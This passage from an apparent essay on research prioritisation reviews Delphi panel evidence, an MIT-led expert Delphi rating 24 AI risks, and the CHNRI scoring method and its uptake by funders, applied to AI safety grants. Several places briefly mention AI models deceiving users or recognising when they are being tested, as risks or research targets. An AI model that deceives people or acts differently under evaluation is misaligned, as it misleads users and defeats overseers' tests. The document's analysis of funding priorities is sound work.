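Students also tended to move toward the true answer, though this effect was weaker. Among students equally far from the median, those with worse answers tended to move more. Dalkey could not explain this, but suggested that the second round somehow brought out knowledge that the first had missed.

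He also concluded that the groups had converged too much. In the first round, average error rose in proportion to the spread of answers, though the correlation for single questions was only 0.26. After feedback, a given spread went with a larger error than before. A narrow range in the last round of a Delphi study therefore makes the panel look better informed than it is, which is a good reason to publish the first-round answers as well.

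Some of the benefit may come from reconsidering rather than from feedback. Dalkey's 1967 paper describes an earlier exercise in which 23 people answered twenty almanac questions, got feedback, and answered again. Another 11 reconsidered their answers without feedback or a reminder of what they had first said. On all but two questions, the second group converged about as much as the first, and its answers were just as accurate. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from reconsidering, though with groups this small, a modest effect of feedback could easily have gone unnoticed.

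More rounds and more explanation did not help either. In one RAND experiment with four rounds, the answers were most accurate in the second. Dalkey could not tell whether the participants had tired or had run out of useful information. In another experiment, students who wrote and read reasons for outlying answers improved no more than a control group that did not. Reasons may still be useful in AI safety. Someone guessing the number of telephones in Africa has few good reasons to share, whereas an AI safety expert may know that a proposed technique failed last month.

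The evidence that Delphi beats an ordinary meeting is mixed. RAND had two groups of five graduate students alternate between answering questions by discussion and by questionnaire. The questionnaires gave the better answer on 13 questions and the discussions on 7. A fair coin would produce a split at least that lopsided about a quarter of the time. Dalkey's 1969 report summarises a stronger result from Robert Campbell's study of business forecasting, in which graduate students made short-range forecasts of 16 economic indices. Those using Delphi did better on 13 indices, and those using whatever methods they liked did better on 2.

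Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the later experiments in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) and counted which method came out ahead:

| Comparison | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of separate individual answers | 12 studies | 2 studies | 2 studies |
| Ordinary group discussion | 5 studies | 1 study | 2 studies |

The comparison with averages matters most here because a one-off survey produces an average of separate answers. A count of 12 to 2 is good evidence that Delphi tends to be more accurate, but it doesn't show how much more. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured ways of running a group. Few studies have tested the method against known answers, and many of those leave out details a reader would need, according to a journal editor's note, *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the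 Delphi Technique*.

Harold Sackman was much harsher in *Delphi Assessment* (1974), also published by RAND. He called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted more rigorous questionnaires to replace it. Given Rowe and Wright's count, that verdict looks too strong for questions with checkable answers, but it has more force for the questions that AI safety funders ask. For example, there is no known answer to how much a decade of alignment theory would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, so nobody can check whether a panel that agrees on an estimate has become more accurate.

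### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* applied the method to AI. Alexander Saeri, Jess Graham, Michael Noetel and colleagues, based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. Each needed two years of relevant work or three substantive contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Of the 826 people whom the team invited or colleagues nominated, 163 completed the survey. The other participants volunteered. Only 4% of participants who gave an employer worked for a frontier AI company.

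The 24 risks, which ranged from discrimination and fraud to AI systems pursuing goals of their own, came from an MIT catalogue that had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The IAPS survey averaged about five raters per sub-area. The larger number of raters would matter even without repeated rounds. When Dalkey drew groups of different sizes from his students' answers, the average error of the median kept falling as the groups grew, up to 29 members, the largest size he tried.

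For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | None, but moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion |

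The levels also had descriptions for eight other kinds of harm, including damage to democracy and privacy. Spreading points over the levels preserves information that a single rating would lose. An expert who is sure a risk will do substantial harm and one who puts 50 points on negligible and 50 on catastrophic both average 3, but a funder worried about catastrophes would want to know which is right.

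Experts did this twice, once for each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Experts also rated how vulnerable various groups and industries were to each risk, and who was responsible for dealing with it.

The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, the organisers showed panellists histograms of the group's answers along with anonymous comments and summaries of them, some written by AI, and invited revisions. Panellists' earlier answers were already filled in, which saved time but made keeping them the easiest option. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

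### What the panel concluded

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. These were the five with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% range) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
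| Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The order within this group means little, because only 0.05 points separate first from fifth on average severity and the ranges for catastrophe all overlap.

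Five risks stayed above 10% even with pragmatic mitigations. Three are in the table: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralization. The other two are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%.

These numbers are very high. The catastrophes could overlap, so one cannot combine the 18 probabilities into the chance that at least one occurs, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for that figure. They treat 10% as a convenient line for comparison, and say that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across it.

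The definition of catastrophe is also broad. It includes a million deaths, but also $100 billion in losses, which some experts thought AI-assisted fraud could reach without any dramatic event. Two panellists might both have answered 20% while one was thinking of a pandemic and the other of five years of fraud. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after testing the questionnaire because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

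Another difficulty is deciding what counts as harm from AI. Commenting on *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), a post by one of the study's authors, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of each risk, not just AI. If they hardly changed, he suggested, AI might only have become associated with dangers that exist anyway. One of the panellists had raised a similar problem, using the example of a statistical test of kidney function that works less well for some patients and can keep them from getting a transplant. The problem was whether to count all the resulting deaths or only those that the most likely alternative test would have prevented. The second figure is the useful one for a funder, but the questionnaire did not specify it.

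How much to trust the panel's judgement about the probability of catastrophe also depends on how well calibrated AI experts are compared with professional forecasters, which is a separate question from how well the Delphi procedure worked.

### How much did the experts agree?

Neither the paper nor its supplement reports how far the ratings moved between rounds, which would best show what the Delphi method added. The supplement does quote experts who changed their minds. One, for example, had rated schools and universities "minimally vulnerable" to failures involving several interacting AI systems, but switched to "highly vulnerable" after reading other experts' comments. Another expert insisted that every group was at least highly vulnerable to false information, while admitting that this "may not be consensus". But a few quotations can't show whether the experts came to agree over the three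 rounds or already agreed at the start.

Experts may also have had only one chance to revise their severity ratings in response to the group. The supplement's example of feedback on severity is from the third round only, while its example for vulnerability is from the second and third rounds.

The comments also show where experts were answering different questions. Some rated ordinary users as highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems because users suffer the consequences. One panellist objected that the attacks are aimed at developers and deployers, so users are harmed without being exposed. They disagreed about what "vulnerable" means, and averaging the ratings would have hidden this. A similar exchange could have explained the IAPS split over verifiable architectures.

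Other disagreements would remain after any number of rounds. Saeri and colleagues point out that experts disagree about vulnerability mostly because they lack evidence, but about responsibility partly because they hold different values. The experiments on accuracy don't apply to questions like whether a cloud company should answer for what its customers' AI agents do, because the answer is not a fact that a panel can estimate.

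Whether a panel has reached "consensus" depends on a rule that the organisers choose. For vulnerability and responsibility, the main paper requires at least 90% of answers to lie within one point of the median and more than 60% to match it exactly. The supplement puts the second figure at 50%, and the captions to the charts mention only the first condition. Suppose 100 experts rate a group's vulnerability as follows:

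| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0 | 18 | 55 | 22 | 5 |

The median is 3, and 95 answers lie within a point of it. This counts as consensus under the supplement's rule but not under the main paper's, because only 55 experts chose the median itself. Other studies define consensus by the interquartile range, or by whether answers have stopped changing between rounds. These answers would meet a rule that the middle half must span no more than one point. RAND's early studies needed no consensus threshold because they only reported the median and the remaining spread.

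The rule can also affect where consensus appears. Saeri and colleagues report consensus in 81% of the cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable" and only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". They take this to mean that experts agree most about the extremes. But if the median is 5 on a five-point scale, at least half of the experts must have answered 5, so a requirement that half of them match the median is almost automatically met, which isn't true when the median is 3. The requirement to be within one point has the opposite effect, because it allows only two answers when the median is 5 and three when it is 3. How much of the gap is real therefore depends on which version of the rule the team applied.

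The Delphi study set no consensus threshold for severity and instead reported averages and distributions. This was sensible because the experts differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were. The list of the most severe risks is an average of conflicting views, so it would be misleading to cite it as something the panel agreed on.

### A ranking of dangers

A funder could not decide which research to support from this ranking alone, even if it were perfectly accurate. Slattery told MIT Sloan that the aim was to work out "who needs to do what differently". The panel judged how bad each danger is, who is exposed to it and who should act. The team did not ask which measures would work or how easily anyone could reduce each risk, and they list this among the study's main limitations. In the formula for marginal value given earlier, severity helps to estimate how much harm could be averted,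 but not what share of the problem the next grant would solve.

The risks also don't match subfields one to one. Addressing dangerous capabilities might require evaluations, control, model security or an international agreement, and a single safeguard on a model could reduce the risk of both cyberattacks and disinformation. Some of the worst risks may need no technical research. Saeri and colleagues argue that competition policy and labour protections are better suited to addressing concentrated power and inequality than technical safeguards are.

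The gap between the two scenarios is not a reliable measure of tractability, although the project's website, MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, ranks the risks by how much mitigations reduce their severity. Average severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points, and the chance of catastrophe fell most for risks that had started high. The team gives three possible reasons, which the data cannot separate: these risks may be easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or their numbers may have had more room to fall.

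The ranking also depends on whether one measures the fall in percentage points or as a share of the starting risk. Pragmatic mitigations cut the chance of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points for both dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, which is a little under half of the starting risk for dangerous capabilities and well over half for competitive dynamics. The questionnaire also set no budget for the mitigations. It described them in one sentence, to avoid steering the answers, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. Even if an expert thought a global effort by governments would halve a risk, we would not know how much they thought $10 million of research would reduce it.

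Saeri and colleagues propose a second Delphi study to fill the gap. Experts would rate possible mitigations for effectiveness and tractability so that decision-makers could weigh costs against benefits. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) have already done part of this in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, which surveyed 76 experts on how effective various measures would be.

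*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) is a smaller Delphi study of mitigations. It took 24 US experts through three rounds in January and February 2025. The experts judged the desirability and feasibility of 11 categories of law and policy. They thought voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks were the most promising, and mandatory audits and mandatory standards among the least. By the end, they had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories.

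Those results are hard to interpret. The panellists may have told one another about real legal and political obstacles, in which case the later answers are better. Alternatively, a few pessimists may have persuaded the others, in which case the first answers could have been just as good. A control group that answered three times without seeing anyone else's views would help to distinguish these explanations. Feasibility also depends on politics, so a low score from early 2025 is weak evidence about what a legislature would accept now.

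The results nevertheless illustrate why the missing question matters. A funder who looked only at the severity of catastrophic harm might fund the drafting of mandatory rules, while one who trusted this panel's view of feasibility would look first at disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who report dangers. A second Delphi designed to help choose between research subfields would also have to attach a sum of money and a deadline to each option, as the IAPS survey did.

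## How does global health score research options, and do funders follow the scores?

The experts in the MIT-led Delphi study judged how bad each AI risk is, but not which research would reduce it. Global health researchers have been scoring research itself for nearly twenty years, often with the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) method. The method dates from 2005, when the World Bank paid the initiative, based in Geneva, to find a way to choose among studies that might prevent child deaths. Igor Rudan, a global health researcher at the University of Edinburgh, led the work. *Setting Priorities in Global Child Health Research Investments* (Rudan, Gibson and colleagues, 2008) gives the full instructions.

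### The procedure

Their fifteen steps come down to these:

1. Funders, or a small team acting for them, fix the context: whose health the research should improve, which burden of disease it should reduce, where, by when, and how much risk they will accept. The team often measures the burden in DALYs (years of healthy life lost to death or illness). A funder with an appetite for risk might put most of its money into one new vaccine, while a cautious one would back many small improvements.
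2. The team chooses the criteria.
3. Researchers propose options, usually a few each.
4. The team removes duplicates, combines similar proposals and rewords vague ones, which typically leaves a list of up to 200.
5. Experts score every option against the criteria, each working alone.
6. Outside stakeholders, such as patients, taxpayers and health workers, say how much each criterion matters to them. They don't need the technical knowledge to judge the options themselves.
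7. The team ranks the options and reports where the experts agreed and disagreed. It repeats the exercise when the context changes.

The five standard criteria follow the path from a study to a healthier population:

| Criterion | What the experts judge |
|---|---|
| Answerability | Whether researchers could design an ethical study that answers the question |
| Effectiveness | Whether the resulting treatment or programme would work |
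| Deliverability | Whether health services could afford it, provide it and keep it going |
| Burden reduction | How much of the disease burden it could remove |
| Equity | Whether it would help the people who are worst off |

The team also sorts the proposals into four types, so that it can see whether a whole kind of research is missing. AI safety has rough counterparts for all four:

| Type | Example in health | Possible counterpart in AI safety |
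|---|---|---|
| Description | Measuring how many newborns die of infection, and why | Measuring how often AI agents deceive their users |
| Delivery | Finding out why families don't use oral rehydration therapy | Finding out why companies don't use an existing safeguard |
| Development | Making a vaccine that survives hot weather | Making a monitoring system cheaper to run |
| Discovery | Inventing a vaccine for a disease that has none | Finding a new theory of safe training |

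An option should be about the size of a research programme lasting up to five years. "Interpretability" would be too broad to score, and the topic of a single paper would be too narrow.

Merging the proposals gives the team a lot of influence. In an exercise on childhood pneumonia, the team reduced 500 ideas from researchers to 158. The scope and wording the team chooses for an idea can change how experts score it.

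The experts never see one another's answers, which is the main difference from a Delphi study. In part IV of *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (2016), Rudan argues that Delphi gives people with strong opinions, and the organisers themselves, too many chances to influence everyone else. But he describes Delphi as rounds of discussion in small groups, which sounds more like the committee meetings that Dalkey and Helmer wanted to replace. A CHNRI score is also an average of separate answers, and Delphi usually beat such averages in the experimental studies that Rowe and Wright reviewed. Keeping the answers separate stops experts from copying one another, but it also means that an expert who has misunderstood an option never finds out.

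### From answers to a score

An expert can answer "yes" (1 point), "no" (0 points) or an informed "maybe" (0.5 points). The "maybe" is for people who know the subject but can neither agree nor disagree. Those who don't know enough leave the answer blank. The score for each criterion is:

criterion score = 100 × total points ÷ number of answers that are not blank

Suppose ten experts consider whether a study could answer its question. Six say yes, two say maybe, one says no and one leaves a blank:

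100 × (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) ÷ 9 ≈ 78

Dividing by nine instead of ten keeps the blank from raising or lowering the score. The 2008 instructions suggest three yes-or-no questions for each criterion, and the team pools all the answers the same way.

The average of the criterion scores is the research priority score. In an example from Rudan and colleagues, an option scores 60 for answerability, 80 for effectiveness, 70 for deliverability, 60 for burden reduction and 80 for equity, so its research priority score is 70. To weight the criteria, stakeholders divide an imaginary $100 among them. If they give $30 to burden reduction, $25 to equity and $15 to each of the others, the score barely changes:

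(15 × 60 + 15 × 80 + 15 × 70 + 30 × 60 + 25 × 80) ÷ 100 = 69.5

Stakeholders can also set a minimum for each criterion, and an option that misses any of the minimums drops out.

The scores show how many experts lean towards yes, but not how strongly, so they are not probabilities. If all ten experts thought a study had a 60% chance of succeeding, all ten might answer yes, which would give the study a score of 100. Rudan's term for what the scores measure, "collective optimism", is about right.

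Small differences in how experts fill in the form also affect the score. If the two who answered "maybe" in the example had left blanks, the score would have been 6 ÷ 7, or 86, which is eight points higher. Yet Rudan and colleagues call the two choices nearly equivalent, and they treat both as missing when they measure agreement between experts.

Averaging the scores is a more serious problem. A study can only reduce disease if it produces an answer, the answer leads to something that works, and the result reaches people. An option that scores 0 for answerability and 100 for every other criterion would achieve nothing, yet its average is 80, which puts it ahead of an option that scores 75 throughout. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this by multiplying importance by tractability. Setting a minimum score for each criterion would also prevent this.

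The burden criterion doesn't distinguish large benefits from very large ones. The sample questions ask whether the research could remove at least 5%, 10% and 15% of the burden, so an option that could remove 15% gets the same score as one that could remove 80%. The importance question in the IAPS survey had the same weakness.

Cost is not among the five criteria, though a team can add it. For funders who want to improve an existing set of grants, Rudan and colleagues suggest choosing whichever set of options has the highest combined score within the budget. This favours cheap options. With $100 million, a funder could support one $100 million programme that scores 90, or ten $10 million programmes that score 30 each. The ten programmes would be chosen because their combined score is 300, even if experts doubt that any of them would do much good.

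### Two invented AI safety options

Suppose a funder wants to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years and has two proposals. One team wants to improve existing tests so that they work on models that can tell when someone is testing them. Another wants to develop a mathematical theory of which training methods prevent a model from learning to deceive. The proposals and all the scores here are invented:

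| Criterion | Change from the health version | Better tests | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability | None | 85 | 35 |
| Effectiveness | Must say how capable the models will be | 60 | 75 |
| Adoption | Replaces deliverability | 80 | 55 |
| Reduction in expected harm | Replaces burden reduction | 40 | 85 |
| Timeliness | Replaces equity | 90 | 25 |
| **Average** | | **71** | **55** |

Answerability carries over easily, and effectiveness mostly does too. But a safeguard that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones, so the experts need to know which models to judge it against.

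Deliverability in health depends on clinics, staff, transport and government budgets. An AI safeguard may need only a few companies to install it, but they may refuse if it slows their products. Experts would therefore have to judge whether companies would adopt it or governments would require it.

Burden reduction is the criterion that needs the biggest change to work for AI. Health researchers can estimate how many children die of pneumonia each year and what share of those deaths a treatment would prevent. An AI catastrophe hasn't happened, so experts would be estimating what share of a forecast death toll the research would prevent.

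The two proposals would get similar scores for equity, since a global catastrophe would affect almost everyone. Equity should remain a criterion when scoring research on fraud, discrimination or job losses. For catastrophic risk, it would be more useful to score whether the results would arrive before companies deploy the systems the research is meant for.

The tests score higher on a simple average. But if stakeholders gave $50 of their $100 to the reduction in expected harm and $12.50 to each of the other criteria, the theory would score higher, by 66 to 59. If they also required at least 40 for answerability, the theory would be excluded. The experts' judgements are the same in all three cases, so the people who set the weights and minimums can affect the result as much as the people who score.

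A funder would also want to add neglectedness as a criterion, perhaps using figures from its own staff, since experts may not know how much money a subfield already gets. Policy advocacy is harder to fit in because a campaign for a bill is not a question that a study can answer. The funder would have to replace answerability with something like the chance that the bill passes.

### The first 50 exercises

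Part VII of *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues, 2017) reviews the first 50 published exercises. The organisers asked nearly 5,000 people for ideas, and more than 3,000 of them sent in about 10,000. They merged these into 4,282 options, an average of 86 per exercise. Scores came from 2,403 people, an average of 48 per exercise. About half of the exercises dealt with child deaths and 16% with mental health.

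Most organisers changed the method. Only a third of exercises kept the five standard criteria, and one used 13. Low cost, feasibility, acceptability and sustainability each appeared in 22% of exercises. The criterion closest to neglectedness, filling a key gap or making a breakthrough, appeared in only two exercises. Outside stakeholders took part in just 13 of the 50 exercises, so most rankings reflected the values of the organisers and experts alone.

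*Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* (Rudan, 2025) reports that researchers had published more than 200 exercises by 2025. The World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF have both adopted the method. Some exercises covered education and, in Australia, walking and cycling, so people can at least complete one outside medicine.

Most of what we know about the method comes from Rudan, who invented it. He led the review of the first 50 exercises, wrote the 2025 history alone, and is co-editor-in-chief of the journal that published both. Sachiyo Yoshida, then his doctoral student, studied how many scorers an exercise needs. Both had a reason to present the method favourably, though that doesn't make their figures wrong.

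The best independent check is a review from the Kirby Institute in Sydney, *How Are Health Research Priorities Set in Low and Middle Income Countries?* (McGregor, Henderson and Kaldor, 2014). It found 91 priority-setting exercises that used various methods. Sixteen used CHNRI, 11 used Delphi and 22 used ordinary conferences and workshops, which supports Rudan's claim that CHNRI was the most popular formal method. McGregor and colleagues also thought that researchers should use recognised methods more consistently, because they make the process easier to repeat and check. They did not test whether CHNRI picks better research than the alternatives.

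### How many scorers are enough?

Yoshida and her supervisors drew larger and larger samples of experts' answers from completed exercises and tracked how the ranking changed. In part II of *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, Yoshida, Cousens and colleagues (2016) say the ranking stabilizes with 30 to 50 scorers. Rudan's 2025 history gives the number as 45 to 55. He adds that an independent group has replicated the finding, but the study he cites, by Manyara and colleagues, examined the size of Delphi panels.

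A ranking is stable if adding more experts of the same kind would probably not change it much. A stable ranking could still be wrong, and experts of another kind might produce a different one. In past exercises, researchers favoured work on new technology, while the managers of health programmes favoured research on putting existing treatments into practice. Researchers were also more optimistic than managers about whether a treatment could reach people, and less optimistic about whether a study could answer its question.

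Many of the invited experts also never answer. With 86 options and five criteria, a scorer has to make 430 judgements, which can take several hours. Yoshida and colleagues say that only about 35% of the people invited to the first 50 exercises did the scoring, although the totals in the 2017 review imply nearly half. The share was much lower in some exercises. In one on childhood pneumonia, 45 of 200 invited researchers took part, and in one on newborn health, 91 of about 600 researchers and programme managers did. Yoshida and colleagues worry that people who know the organisers are more likely both to reply and to agree with them. They point out that inviting more people makes the sample larger but doesn't remove this bias. Persuading more of the original invitees to answer is more useful.

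Even a panel of 50 leaves a wide margin of error. If 70% of 48 scorers answer yes, the standard error of that criterion score is:

100 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 48) ≈ 6.6

The 95% range for a single score is about 13 points either side. For the average of five such scores, it is about 6 points either side if the errors are independent, and up to 13 if the same experts are optimistic about everything. Rudan says the scores in an exercise typically run from just above 90 to below 20. With 86 options over that range, neighbours are on average less than a point apart. A funder can therefore trust the difference between the top and bottom of such a list, but not between 5th and 15th place. Two of Rudan's collaborators, Peige Song and Yajie Zhu, have since added confidence intervals to the method and a check for groups of experts who score alike.

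The IAPS survey fell far short of 50 scorers per option, because respondents rated only the sub-areas they chose. Getting 50 ratings for each sub-area would have taken 5,250 assessments, nearly ten times as many as IAPS collected. Yoshida and colleagues recommend that experts who are short of time score every option on one or two criteria, rather than a few options on all the criteria. The same experts then judge every option, and nobody can score only their favourites. But experts then have to judge options they know little about or leave blanks.

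### Short deadlines and delivery research

Across the first 50 exercises, delivery research often ranked highest, particularly in poorer countries. It also ranked highly in a later national exercise in India, where 893 experts scored the options and about 70% of the top ten priorities in each field were delivery research. McGregor and colleagues found a similar pattern across several methods. Among the 24 exercises whose top ten priorities they could classify, 35% of the priorities in the median exercise were delivery research and none were discovery research.

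Rudan and colleagues attribute this partly to short deadlines. Of the first 50 exercises, 37 set a ten-year deadline for results and another 10 set a shorter one. A new vaccine may take more than ten years to invent, test and distribute, whereas researchers can find out within a few years why parents aren't using an existing treatment. Rudan and colleagues think a horizon of 20 or 30 years would have moved priorities towards development and discovery.

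That is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Only three of the 50 exercises looked more than ten years ahead, and they also differed from the others in subject. Most exercises dealt with child deaths in poor countries, where effective treatments existed but didn't reach everyone. Delivery research would probably have scored well there under any deadline. Discovery research scored better on dementia, which had hardly any effective treatments. Asking the same experts to score the same options under two deadlines would separate the effect of the deadline from that of the subject.

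Funders may also be right to prefer delivery. If children are dying for lack of an existing treatment, getting it to them may well be the best use of the money. AI safety funders face a similar choice, but with less certainty about how much time they have and whether existing safeguards work. Someone who expects transformative AI within three years has good reason to pay for the adoption of existing safeguards, unless they won't work on such systems. In that case, discovery is more urgent, but there is little time for it. A funder who is unsure of the deadline could score the options twice, with horizons of three and fifteen years, and look for those that do well in both.

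### Did funders follow the scores?

Rudan compares the results of the CHNRI method to the information investors have about companies before they buy shares, and calls it a misconception that the method dictates where funders should invest. Even so, hundreds of experts have spent hours on these exercises in the hope of influencing research. In their 2017 review, Rudan and colleagues wrote that an effect on funders still had to be demonstrated.

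The WHO tried early on to find out how funders would react to CHNRI priorities. In March 2009 it invited 40 representatives of funding organisations to Geneva to look at the results of five exercises it had commissioned on the main causes of child deaths. Sixteen agreed to take part, on condition of anonymity (Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues, 2016, *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, part I). For each of the five causes, they ranked the top ten research priorities by how likely their organisation was to fund them, and divided an imaginary $100 among them.

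Rudan and colleagues concluded that the priorities differed substantially in their appeal to funders. If funders had found them all equally attractive, each would have received about $10. The actual averages ran from $2.50 to $20.10, and the average ranks from 3.7 to 7.2. Four priorities stood out, all about delivery. They included how well community health workers treat respiratory infections and what stops families from using oral rehydration therapy.

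The ranks don't support this very well. If 16 people rank ten items at random, the average rank of an item has a mean of 5.5 and a standard error of about 0.72. Among 50 such averages, the lowest would typically be about 3.9 and the highest about 7.1, almost the same as the real figures. The representatives may therefore have agreed on very little. The dollar amounts could be stronger evidence, depending on how much the individual answers varied, which Rudan and colleagues do not report. The representatives were also only predicting what their organisations would do, and they committed no money.

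In the discussion afterwards, the representatives said that they also cared about value for money, novelty, the strength of the research team, and whether a project fitted with what they already funded. None of these is a standard CHNRI criterion. Rudan and colleagues sensibly concluded that funders should help choose the criteria before scoring starts.

Later evidence on funding is sparse. McGregor and colleagues found no sign of an implementation or follow-up strategy in 71 of their 91 exercises (78%). This suggests that most organisers had no published plan for turning a list into research. It doesn't prove that funders ignored the results, since a report published soon after an exercise can't describe grants made years later. Donors took part in only 16% of the exercises, while researchers took part in all of them.

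One study did check whether researchers had taken up a list of priorities. In 2014, a WHO department used CHNRI to choose 20 priorities for research on newborn health. Gupta, Rao and colleagues (2022), in *Global newborn health research priorities identified in 2014*, searched for studies on each priority from the following eight years. They judged uptake to be high for eight priorities and moderate for eleven. Nobody had properly studied the remaining one, whether it is effective to train community health workers to treat newborns with sepsis at home.

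The list didn't necessarily cause the research, though 19 out of 20 is an impressive result. *Setting research priorities to improve global newborn health and prevent stillbirths*, written by the exercise's organisers, concedes that experts may have given the highest scores to familiar topics, including research already in progress. If so, much of the research would have gone ahead without the list. A fairer test would compare the top 20 with 20 options that the same experts ranked in the middle. Yoshida, who led the 2014 exercise, also helped assess its success.

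### What happened to the James Lind Alliance's lists?

There is more detailed evidence on a different method, the priority setting partnerships of the James Lind Alliance, a British organisation founded in 2003. Each partnership brings patients, carers and health professionals together to agree on the ten most important unanswered questions about a condition. They settle this Top 10 at a workshop, rather than having researchers score the questions. For *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (2020), Staley, Crowe and colleagues interviewed 20 people familiar with 25 of these partnerships.

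They heard of no researcher who had changed plans to work on a Top 10 question or dropped a topic because it wasn't on a list. Researchers mostly cited the lists in grant applications to strengthen the case for studies they already wanted to do. Some interviewees suspected applicants of stretching a broad priority to cover a favourite project. If they are right, a simple count of grants that "address a priority" would be misleading.

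The lists had more influence when a charity with its own research budget led the partnership. These charities wrote the priorities into their strategies, launched calls for proposals on them, or used them to help judge applications. Parkinson's UK, for example, joined other charities in a call for proposals on managing incontinence, which had appeared on several lists. But none of the charities in the study restricted its funding to the priorities, and one interviewee thought patients might never suggest some of the basic science that medicine needs.

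Money alone wasn't always enough to get priorities studied. Some calls for proposals drew a poor response, apparently because too few researchers had the skills or the interest. One funder wrote a call without consulting the partnership, and worded it so poorly that nobody could write a proposal for it. The partnership on Lyme disease, whose treatment is controversial, couldn't recruit any clinical researchers to its steering group. Seven years later, no British study had taken up its priorities.

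Twenty interviews can't show how often any of this happens. Many of the interviewees had run partnerships and might have been expected to exaggerate their influence, so their failure to name a researcher who had changed course is more convincing. Staley and colleagues knew of no formal audit of how many Top 10 questions had received funding.

Children's emergency medicine in Britain and Ireland is a more encouraging case. In 2015, a network of hospital researchers chose its research priorities through a modified Delphi process. According to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*, studies across several hospitals have since addressed most of them, and some of those studies have changed national guidelines. The network also organised the research itself, so it didn't have to persuade anyone else to act. Its members may have chosen questions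 they already meant to study, and patients and families had no say.

An AI safety funder could copy the useful part of this arrangement by running the exercise itself and reserving a budget for the results before anyone starts scoring. It could also publish its reasons whenever it passes over a high-scoring option. Outsiders could then check whether the scores had changed any grants. The funder would still need to find people to do the work, which is already a problem for Coefficient Giving in the subfields where it is looking for founders.

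## Should money follow the burden of harm?

One CHNRI criterion is how much of the disease burden a piece of research could remove. A simpler rule would drop the other criteria and the expert panel, and give each disease a share of the research budget equal to its share of the burden. The philosopher Philip Kitcher and his collaborators call this the fair-share principle. Under this principle, leaving aside how hard each disease is to study, one that causes 5% of the suffering should get 5% of the money. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* (Wang, 2026) shows that many researchers who analyse health budgets assume some version of it.

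Letting money follow the burden of harm appeals to people who worry that experts favour their own fields, because experts don't vote on how the money is divided. But the rule requires a figure for the harm each problem causes. Health researchers have spent more than thirty years producing such figures, and nobody has produced comparable ones for AI.

### Measuring the burden of disease

The usual unit is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY:

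DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

Researchers calculate years of life lost by multiplying the number of deaths by the years that the people who died could still have expected to live. They calculate years lived with disability by multiplying the number of cases by how long a case lasts and by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death.

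Suppose ten people catch a disease. Two of them die at 50, when they could have expected another 35 years, so together they lose 70 years of life. The other eight live for five years with a disability weighted at 0.25, which adds 8 × 5 × 0.25 = 10 years. The total burden of the disease is 80 DALYs.

The DALY makes very different problems comparable. According to the figures Wang cites, back and neck pain caused 3.37% of the world's DALYs in 2019, while malaria and tuberculosis together caused 3.8%. The fair-share principle would therefore give research on back and neck pain nearly as much money as research on malaria and tuberculosis, which kill many young people. The philosopher Joseph Millum would give extra weight to the people who are worst off, which would favour malaria, but somebody would have to decide how much.

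### Does research money follow the burden?

*The Relation between Funding by the National Institutes of Health…* (Gross, Anderson and Powe, 1999) compared what the US agency spent on 29 conditions with several measures of their burden. Funding was unrelated to how many people had a condition or how many developed it each year. Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) predicted funding best, but explained only 39% of the variation. AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia received generous funding relative to their burden on every measure, while chronic lung disease and peptic ulcers received little.

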